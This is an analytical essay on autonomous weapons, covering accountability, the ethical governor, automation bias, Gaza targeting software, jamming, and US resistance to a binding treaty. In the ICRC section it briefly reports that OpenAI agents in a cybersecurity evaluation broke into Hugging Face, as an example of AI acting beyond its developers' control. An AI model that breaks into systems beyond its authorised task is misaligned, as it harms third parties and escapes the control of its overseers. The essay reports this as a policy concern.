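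Both camps agree that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, a principle the expert group adopted in 2019 with American support. In March 2026, more than 70 states went further and backed a binding standard that would require human control, or context-appropriate judgement and control, from design to use. In January, Human Rights Watch had asked the group to restore a sentence its drafters had deleted, which would have required the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use".

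That sentence addresses the problem better than a bare statement that humans remain responsible, because it sets conditions under which someone could fairly be held responsible. Under this wording, the major's army should not have given her the munition for use in a district where civilians drove the same kind of truck, because an error rate from trials at a test range did not make its effects predictable there.

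### Closing the gap

The operating logs that the Holy See wants could help establish the clear chain of responsibility that Pope Leo demands in his encyclical. But Filler warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log shows how a system reached its output, but somebody must still answer for it. The munition's log would show that the family's truck closely matched the stored profile, which would prove only that the munition worked, not who was responsible.

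To close the gap, an army would also have to record who wrote the profile, what else they knew it would match, who accepted the error rate, and who judged that this rate would hold in this district. Each of those people would need enough information and authority to refuse, and the record would have to show that they could really have done so. Investigators outside the unit would need access to the results of all the weapon's attacks, because its error rate cannot be worked out from one death.

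The law would also have to cover conduct that is worse than bad luck but falls short of recklessness. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might do this. A legislature could, for instance, make it a crime for procurement officials as well as field officers to approve or launch an autonomous weapon with gross negligence. For deaths that involve no fault, states could agree to compensate the families without requiring proof of a breach. This would not give the families a culprit, but the state that chose to run the risk would pay for the harm.

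An army that claims to have such an arrangement could test it before any war by staging an attack on an empty surplus truck, giving outside investigators the records, and seeing whether they can name the people whose decisions led to the attack. The arrangement fails if they can name only the corporal.

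## Whether machines would spare more civilians than people do

Identifying who is responsible for a wrongful death does not help the person who died. Defenders of autonomous weapons say machines could prevent many such deaths, because they never fire out of fear, rage or revenge and can hold their fire even at the risk of being destroyed. If they are right, a ban meant to protect people would result in some deaths that the weapons would have prevented.

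The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in detail in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines would spare more civilians than people do. He starts from two assumptions, which he also set out in The World (2013): wars will continue, and armies will eventually fight them with autonomous systems. He therefore compares robots with human soldiers. He expects robots to break the rules less often than people do, though not to behave perfectly.

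When a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint at dusk, the soldier on duty has perhaps three seconds to decide whether to shoot. If he waits and the car carries a bomb, he dies, so he has a strong reason to shoot a driver who may only have missed the sign. A robot can wait for better evidence because its army would lose only a machine. Arkin adds that engineers can give robots better sensors than human eyes, that software can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can, and that a robot working beside soldiers could report crimes they commit and so deter others.

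He also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress notice only what fits the story they already believe. His example is the *USS Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew thought the airliner was an attacking aircraft descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing.

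Some of these advantages have little to do with autonomy. A pilot who steers a drone from another continent doesn't risk his life either, and he can use the same sensors. A robot that reports crimes doesn't need a weapon. But autonomy would remove the pilot's own anger, tiredness and stubbornness, so Arkin's case depends on how much harm those do.

### What soldiers in Iraq told the Army

His main evidence is a survey from the Iraq war. An Army team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006, and asked about battlefield ethics for the first time (Harben 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). The figures below come from Arkin's summary, except those on torture, which come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and those on reporting a comrade, which come from ReliefWeb.

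| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade | 41% | 44% |
| I would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person | 55% | 40% |
| I have mistreated non-combatants | about 10% | about 10% |

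Mistreatment here meant needlessly damaging property, or needlessly hitting or kicking someone. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report it. That supports Arkin's claim that emotion leads soldiers to break the rules. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That was probably true of most, but one in ten had reported some mistreatment.

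None of these figures is a rate of unlawful killing, and none compares a soldier with a machine. A robot would never kick a prisoner out of frustration, but it might kill a farmer for reasons no soldier would have. Armies can also train soldiers to behave better. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which ethics training during a deployment reduced the unethical behaviour that troops reported. A fair comparison would be between robots and properly trained, rested soldiers.

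Arkin also cites S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that only 15% of the men he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since doubted Marshall's methods. But if many soldiers are reluctant to shoot, the figure may weaken Arkin's case, because that reluctance must sometimes save a civilian, and a robot that fires whenever its rules require would not have it.

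### How the ethical governor works

A machine without emotions can still kill the wrong person. Arkin's proposed solution is software called the ethical governor, which Archbishop Tomasi said would not be enough even if it worked. It is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast, and it sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype with US Army funding, and it works in seven steps.

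1. The robot's control software proposes an attack on something its sensors have found.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission details into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". To count a target as identified, the sensors must be more certain than a threshold that people fixed before the mission.
3. It retrieves the rules in force. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and nobody can change them without a special two-key permission. Orders for the particular mission go into a temporary store.
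4. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one, it blocks the attack.
5. It looks for an order that requires the attack. If it finds none, it also blocks the attack, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough.
6. It estimates the harm from each available weapon and release point, looking for a combination that destroys the target with the least damage. A table limits the civilian harm it may accept, according to the target's military importance on a scale of one to five.
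7. If a combination passes, the weapon may fire. If none does, the governor reports which rule stood in the way, and the robot makes another plan.

The team demonstrated the governor in a simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi.

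In both scenarios the simulation had already established that the targets were enemy forces. The designers call accurate identification a major assumption of their research. Everything after the second step is checking and arithmetic, which computers do well, but the governor would process a wedding party in the same way if the sensors had labelled it as a gathering of fighters. Somebody also has to fill in the table, and the prototype's values were invented. In a real war an officer would have to decide in advance how many deaths among people in taxis would be acceptable in order to destroy a convoy.

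Arkin acknowledges that it is too early to know whether his project will succeed, and he lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. His design requires only that the robot's attacks stay within rules that people wrote. The robot does not need a conscience, which Pope Leo's encyclical says no artificial system can have.

### The case in law and diplomacy

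Michael Schmitt, an American professor of military law, defended autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. He distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody could direct it at a military target in any circumstances. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer could still lawfully attack tanks in an empty desert or warships on the open sea. An officer who sent it into a city would break the law, as would one who fired unguided rockets there.

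Schmitt thinks proportionality is manageable too. Armies already use formal methods to estimate how many civilians a strike is likely to harm, and a commander could set cautious limits before launch. He also points out that the duty of precaution may favour autonomous weapons. When several weapons would bring the same military advantage, attackers must choose the one they expect to harm the fewest civilians, if feasible. If that weapon is autonomous, an officer who uses a different one could be breaking the law.

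The United States agrees. In 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that bans would hold back "smart" weapons and favour existing "dumb" ones that may put civilians at greater risk. It said the technology could combine readings from several sensors to identify targets more accurately, and could aim at one part of a target from a chosen angle, using less force. It could also give commanders "tactical patience", because an army that can respond very quickly can watch a suspicious vehicle for longer before deciding. According to the UN transcript, Russia's delegate similarly said in September 2026 that these weapons can significantly reduce negative effects under humanitarian law, but did not explain how.

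The American points all describe plausible ways that fewer civilians might die, but none of them measures whether fewer do. Several also apply to a weapon whose operator picks the target with help from better software, so they support smarter weapons more clearly than autonomous ones.

Arkin's and Schmitt's arguments both lead to the moral conclusion that if autonomous weapons would kill fewer innocent people than whatever armies would otherwise use, banning them would result in more innocent deaths. People who believe killing by machine is wrong even when the machine is accurate can still support a ban, but they would have to accept those additional deaths.

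Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians depends on how often armies attack as well as how accurately. Suppose autonomous munitions kill half as many civilians per attack as piloted drones do. If an army that no longer needs a pilot for each drone launches three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half. Defenders of the weapon could rightly blame commanders for the extra attacks, but a government deciding whether to permit it should still count those deaths.

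### What the Red Cross expects machines to get wrong

The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons would spare civilians in practice, and it worries about soldiers as well. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Nobody may attack a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, but his uniform, body heat and rifle may be just as they were a minute earlier. Under Arkin's procedure, the robot should call soldiers to take a target prisoner if he has surrendered or been wounded, but this only helps if the robot detects the surrender or the wound.

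A large AI model running in a data centre might well recognise a man with his hands up, but a munition has to do it within seconds, in smoke, with a moving camera and a small onboard computer, and often with no radio link to a larger one. It also has to deal with men who crawl, wave a shirt, or raise only one hand because the other arm is broken. Soldiers misread these cases too, and sometimes they shoot prisoners on purpose. The ICRC argues that these judgements depend on context, and that sensors capture very little of it.

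Objects can also lose or gain protection. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops and then returns. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but an hour later it may have the same outline and be full of schoolchildren. Tanks and warships rarely become civilian, so a weapon that attacks only them is much less likely to hit something protected.

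Neural networks are also hard to test, because engineers can try one on thousands of images without finding out what it will do with an image unlike any of them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes an American test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a robot's software to detect Marines walking about, then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. Failing to notice a person in this test would not have killed a civilian, but the results show how quickly an opponent can find situations that the training left out, and a civilian could end up in such a situation by accident.

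The ICRC wants new rules for both problems. In June 2026 the ICRC set out two tiers, and its August paper supplies more exact wording:

- **Unpredictable weapons:** states would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately anticipate and limit.
- **Weapons that target people:** states would prohibit any autonomous weapon that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents a person.
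- **All other autonomous weapons:** states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of use. The targets would have to be military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

Laurent Gisel, an ICRC official, said in Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation does not want to prohibit every autonomous weapon. A ship's defensive gun that fires at missiles could stay in service, as could a Harpy that attacks military radars. The expert group's July draft already forbade using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It did not forbid weapons that target people, and its drafters had removed an earlier provision that restricted targets to objectives that are military by nature.

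The restriction would not prevent every mistake. Army trucks are arguably military by nature, so the restriction might have allowed the munition that killed a family in a surplus army truck. To protect that family, the army would have had to search a smaller area for a shorter time, or find out which vehicles local people drove.

The ICRC disputes the claim that better technology makes war more humane, saying that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks precision is enough to protect civilians, since a precise bomb hits whatever people aim it at. But it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because people chose most of the targets in those wars.

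The ICRC (2026) gave a newer reason in November 2026, in a statement regretting that the review conference had not launched treaty negotiations. It said that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (2026). That July, for instance, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, as the evaluation group METR reported in August. Those agents were far more flexible than the software in a munition, so the incident is most relevant to weapons that might one day run on similar models.

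### Looking for a few fighters among many civilians

Even a predictable and very accurate classifier can flag more civilians than fighters if fighters are rare where an army uses it. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 adults in a town are fighters, and a classifier catches 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It flags 95 fighters and 99 of the 9,900 civilians. More than half of the people it would attack are civilians, although it classifies almost 99% of the adults correctly.

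The same classifier gives very different results in other places.

| 10,000 adults, of whom | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 are fighters | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1,000 are fighters | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 9,900 are fighters | 9,405 | 1 | 0.01% |

A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise the weapon as 99% accurate, and a buyer would still not know whether it mostly kills soldiers. To bring the civilian share in the first town down to one in twenty, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%. Keeping the weapon out of the town would be easier, which is why limits on where it can be used matter so much.

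Soldiers who shot everyone who looked suspicious to them would kill civilians in similar proportions, for the same reason. A second check based on different information can help both soldiers and software. If someone with an independent source, as accurate as the classifier, reviewed all 194 people, about 90 fighters and one civilian would remain on the list. But if the reviewer saw only the data that misled the software, or approved whatever it proposed, most of the 99 civilians would stay on the list. Much of the evidence from wars and laboratories is about whether people provide that second check.

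### The Patriot batteries in 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado, which the system mistook for an anti-radar missile. The battery queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

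The second was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot's radar had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes an officer who ordered the launchers made ready but did not yet intend to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

Neither case involved civilians. The people who shot down the Tornado had accepted a computer's classification, so that case is mainly evidence about decision support. The F/A-18 case is much closer to a death caused by an autonomous weapon, because software chose the target and launched the missiles after people had switched on a mode they had not fully considered.

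The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record in a report published in 2005. The batteries had engaged eleven targets, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Eight of the missile engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth was a probable one. The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units (up to 40 American, the rest allied). Because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy targets over Iraq, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. The board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

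In its 2024 submission, the United States cited the Patriot and Aegis as systems that states had used for decades "without legal controversy". This is correct in the narrow sense that no treaty forbids such automatic functions. But Iran did take the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down, and the two governments settled the case in 1996. The *Vincennes* crew had ignored correct information from its computer, while the Patriot crews acted on wrong information from theirs. Together, the cases don't support a simple rule that people should trust the machine more, or less.

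### How people treat a computer's advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias by asking 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and they knew the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two times in three.

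Officers choosing whom to kill may behave differently from students in a simulator, and training may help. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to the military one, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some had advice from an AI system and some from a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course for officers might therefore increase their over-reliance on AI.

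Both experiments are about decision support and people supervising automatic weapons, so they don't measure how accurately a weapon chooses targets without human involvement. They undermine the idea that putting a person in front of a screen makes a strike safe. The United States similarly says in its submission that an operator who only presses a button reflexively to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. A defender of autonomy might conclude that removing such an operator would lose very little. An opponent would conclude that armies should give the operator more time and better information. The base-rate example supports the opponent's conclusion, because a real second check removes nearly all the errors.

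People can also deceive themselves without a computer's advice, even when they have time to decide. In August 2021 American officers in Kabul watched a white car for about eight hours before destroying it with a drone-launched missile. They killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, since the officers had come to see an aid worker's errands as preparations for a bombing. If Arkin is right, a machine without that bias might have spared the family, but it might instead have matched the car to a target profile within a minute and fired.

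### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

The largest recent use of targeting software was in Gaza. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The most detailed account of how officers used such software is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

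The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Before the army began relying on it widely, officers had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the software right about 90% of the time. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Reviewers spent about twenty seconds on each name and mostly checked only that the target was a man. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians as well. Officers used other software to learn when a marked man had gone home, where his family was.

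The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either version against the military's records.

If the officers' account is accurate, it is evidence about decision support and does not show that the software chose worse than human analysts would have. Most of the reported harm to families came from the number of civilians commanders were willing to kill and from the practice of bombing men at home, and a more accurate target list would not have changed either.

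The investigation raises a problem for Arkin, who hopes that machines' coldness will protect civilians from revenge. One officer said that people trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. In this account, grieving people still decided how the software was used, and its coldness may have helped them go further.

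There is less public evidence about the war with Iran in 2026. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon is using AI-powered weapons and tools there, including Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model. Stop Killer Robots notes that reports have linked American military AI in Iran, like Israel's in Gaza, to serious harm to civilians. It rightly treats this separately from autonomous weapons, because a language model that helps staff sort intelligence is decision support. Nobody can tell whether the model made a given strike better or worse without knowing what it proposed and what officers then checked.

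### The comparison nobody has published

To settle whether autonomous weapons spare more civilians than people do, researchers would have to compare attacks that differ only in who or what chose the target. They could match attacks by type of target, number of civilians nearby and rules of engagement. An autonomous weapon would choose the targets in one group, a drone pilot with enough time and good video would choose them in the second, and a pilot who also had software suggestions would choose them in the third. Investigators who did not know which method the army had used would count the civilians killed for each military target destroyed. They would also count fighters killed while surrendering or wounded.

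Testing whether autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than pilots do would require data on many attacks. If pilots killed civilians in 2% of attacks and autonomous weapons in 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The best-known claim of a fully autonomous attack in Ukraine involved ten drones, and nobody recorded what they did.

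No army has published data comparing civilian harm from attacks in which machines chose the targets with harm from attacks in which people did. Armies have reasons to keep their weapons' logs secret, since an enemy could learn from them how a weapon recognises targets and how to avoid it. Outsiders often don't know whether a person or a machine chose the target. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons, according to a news report in ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Casualty counts seldom help, because they group weapons by type. A UN report cited by Mother Jones attributes more than 80% of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes, some of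 them by semi-autonomous drones, but does not use that figure to distinguish how each target was chosen.

Even with complete records, comparing total civilian deaths from autonomous and human-controlled weapons would be misleading. Armies want autonomy most where jamming has cut the radio link to the operator, which tends to be near the front, where few civilians remain. Autonomous weapons could therefore look safer only because there were fewer civilians to hit.

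An army could first test targeting software without putting anyone at risk by running it on video from past missions in which people chose the targets. It has thousands of hours of this video, and for some missions it knows who turned out to be in the building or the car. Independent investigators could compare what the software would have attacked, and when, with what the crews chose. The recordings would have to include flights on which crews held their fire, to show whether the software would have done the same. The test could not show how many more attacks the army would launch once it no longer needed a pilot for each one.

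## Why the major military powers resist binding limits

Generals might want autonomous weapons even if the weapons saved no civilian lives. Machines can react faster than people and keep fighting without a radio link, and a few soldiers can use many of them. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the big arms producers that opposed binding rules at the November conference. In Geneva these governments argue mainly that existing law is sufficient, but their military reasons show more clearly what they would lose under a treaty.

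### Speed

The horizon blocks a ship's radar, so the crew may first detect a low-flying missile about 25 kilometres away. At 800 metres a second, the missile arrives in 31 seconds. If four come at once from different directions, the crew has less than eight seconds for each. In its 2024 submission, the United States argued that a machine can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner can. It also expects autonomous functions to be more appropriate than manual control in more situations as engineering improves.

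The argument from speed is very strong when the target is a weapon in flight, but much weaker when it is a lorry on a farm road, because the operator then usually has minutes to decide. The treaty the ICRC wants would let ships keep their defensive guns, so the need for speed in defence doesn't explain why a state would oppose it.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new, unpublished targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg obtained. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says the doctrine describes a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though it acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official told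 Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine is about the future, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the official, but together the two statements suggest that the Pentagon wants to keep an option it says it is not yet using.

### What jamming does to a drone

Suppose a pilot is flying a small drone towards a column of enemy trucks ten kilometres away. He needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. One of the trucks carries a jammer, a transmitter that fills the same frequencies with noise.

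Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. When the drone is 500 metres from the jammer and ten kilometres from the pilot, the pilot is twenty times as far away as the jammer. If both transmit with equal power over open ground, the noise reaching the drone is 20², or 400, times stronger than the commands. A jammer ten times as powerful raises that to 4,000. The pilot could increase his transmitter's power, but a stronger signal makes it easier for the enemy to find and shell him.

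If an operator loses contact with a drone two kilometres from a column of trucks, the drone, flying at 20 metres a second, needs another 100 seconds to reach the column. In that time, trucks driving at half its speed travel a kilometre. The drone's designers have to decide in advance what it does for those 100 seconds.

| With no link, the drone | Who chose the target | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
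| Flies to stored coordinates | A person | The trucks have moved a kilometre |
| Follows an object that the pilot marked | The pilot | The pilot had to recognise it from two kilometres away |
| Searches for a match with a target profile | Software | It may attack the wrong thing, and nobody can call it off |

Marking a target before a jammer cuts off the drone's pilot is difficult. At a distance of two kilometres, a cheap camera with a 90-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide covers four kilometres of ground, so a seven-metre truck takes up about one pixel. At 200 metres the truck takes up eleven pixels, enough to make out a vehicle, but by then the pilot has lost the connection and only the onboard software can use the image. Jamming therefore gives an army a reason to move from drones that follow a target the pilot has marked to drones that find targets themselves.

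Weapons already in use show parts of this progression. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could likewise pursue a target once an operator had selected it. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous loitering munition, can reportedly select its own target without any link to an operator.

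Armies have other ways to get around jamming. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones connected to the pilot by an optical fibre that unreels behind them, so radio jammers can't cut off the pilot's view before impact. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees. A zoom camera would let the pilot choose a target from further away, but it would cost more. An army that gave up drones that hunt for targets on their own could still fight under jamming, but it would lose range, spend more money and be unable to carry out some attacks. The military case for these drones therefore depends on how large those losses are, which few outsiders can measure.

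### Cheap weapons in large numbers

A pilot can give full attention to only one drone, so an army that wants a thousand in the air needs a thousand pilots and a thousand video channels. Anduril, an American arms company, advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". If one operator commands a hundred drones and each proposes a target within the same ten minutes, the operator has an average of six seconds per target. Either software then makes the choice or the operator's approval means very little.

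Numbers of weapons matter because of what American officers call the cost exchange, the price of a weapon compared with the price of stopping it. If a drone costs $20,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $1 million, an attacker who sends a hundred drones spends $2 million and may use up $100 million of missiles. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that "winning the cost exchange" is part of the mission of a planned US Autonomous Warfare Command. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September, and its organisers want the command operating by 1 October 2027.

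Hegseth named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France eventually won that war. The enemy can afford cheap weapons too, so the power that has most to gain from them in the first year may have a good deal to lose by the fifth. Much of the saving comes from the low price of the drone, whether a person or a machine steers it, and autonomy also saves the cost of the pilot.

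Autonomy can also save the pilot's life. Drone crews near the front are targets, and their transmissions help the enemy locate them. If the drone needs no link, the crew can launch it and leave. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army wants to speed more autonomous systems into service by fiscal year 2028. They would be used for artillery and missile fire, reconnaissance, supply by boat, and breaching. Breaching means clearing a path through mines and obstacles, often under fire, and it is among the most dangerous jobs soldiers do. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover machines that clear mines or deliver ammunition, because they don't choose anyone to kill.

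### If the enemy builds them anyway

Governments also fear that a rival will keep the weapons they give up. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates in Geneva regularly argue that fixed standards of control would weaken their forces against adversaries not bound by them. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that American policy has to consider "what the adversaries are doing".

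This fear is a good reason not to disarm alone, but whether it is a reason to refuse a treaty depends on what a government would choose if it could trust its rival. A government that would prefer neither side to have the weapons needs assurance, and a verifiable treaty that binds its rival would provide some. A government that expects to stay ahead would refuse even a treaty that everyone was certain to keep. Officials seldom say publicly which position their government holds, because the first sounds weak and the second aggressive.

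### The United States

The United States gives a legal reason for resisting binding limits. Its 2024 submission called existing humanitarian law "the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations" for autonomous weapons. But with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain, it also proposed draft articles that would forbid weapons designed to target civilians, weapons whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, and weapons whose attacks commanders would not be responsible for. A law-abiding army would give up nothing by accepting these bans, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that cause them excessive harm.

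The more useful part of the draft would require good faith and due diligence from soldiers who rely on software to choose targets. Whether their reliance was lawful could depend on how well they expected the software to perform, what alternatives they had, and how urgent the situation was. An officer could apply this to a real decision, but urgency would excuse more reliance on the software when the officer has the least time to notice a mistake.

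The American delegation prefers "judgement" to "control" because a person can lose control of a machine that is still doing what the person wants. Its example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The pilot has less control for a few seconds but survives. The example is fair, but it doesn't carry over easily to targeting. Engineers can know years in advance that every pilot will want to avoid crashing, but nobody can know that early whether a commander would want to destroy a particular truck outside a particular farmhouse.

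In September 2026, a senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, according to Military Times. The United States wanted guidelines instead of a treaty, and it formally approached at least six countries for support on the draft text. Other diplomats said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. After the text was agreed, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

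At the United Nations preparatory meeting the following week, the American delegate praised the result and asked for several more years of work, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The delegate also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law. Before the November conference, the United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, as Reuters reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, published in The Straits Times.

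States have honest reasons to want time. The expert group, for instance, had not settled when an army must repeat its legal review of a weapon after modifying it. But five years would have lasted until 2031, well after the dates the Pentagon has set for its new command and the Army has set for its autonomous systems. No published document connects the two timetables, but a state that expects to have the weapons in service by then has little reason to hurry.

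### Directive 3000.09

American officials often cite their own rules as evidence that they don't need a treaty. The main one is Directive 3000.09, whose current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive set the American standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgement, and the United States says the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible.

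Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive, told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive requires engineers to test a weapon realistically and lawyers to review it. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having such a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

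The directive's effect depends largely on how officers read its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. An article in Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the group. If they may, they are doing much the same thing as an autonomous weapon.

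Policy sometimes prevents American weapons from using all their capabilities. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks, but an operator still decides whether each attack goes ahead, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Just Security concludes that the US military does not appear to authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons currently, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. The military is also reportedly developing armed jet skis that might qualify as such weapons.

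Officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Yet the United States says it wrote the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, which can attack without further intervention by an operator.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no reliable public report shows that the Pentagon has issued the update. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest known, though it may already be out of date.

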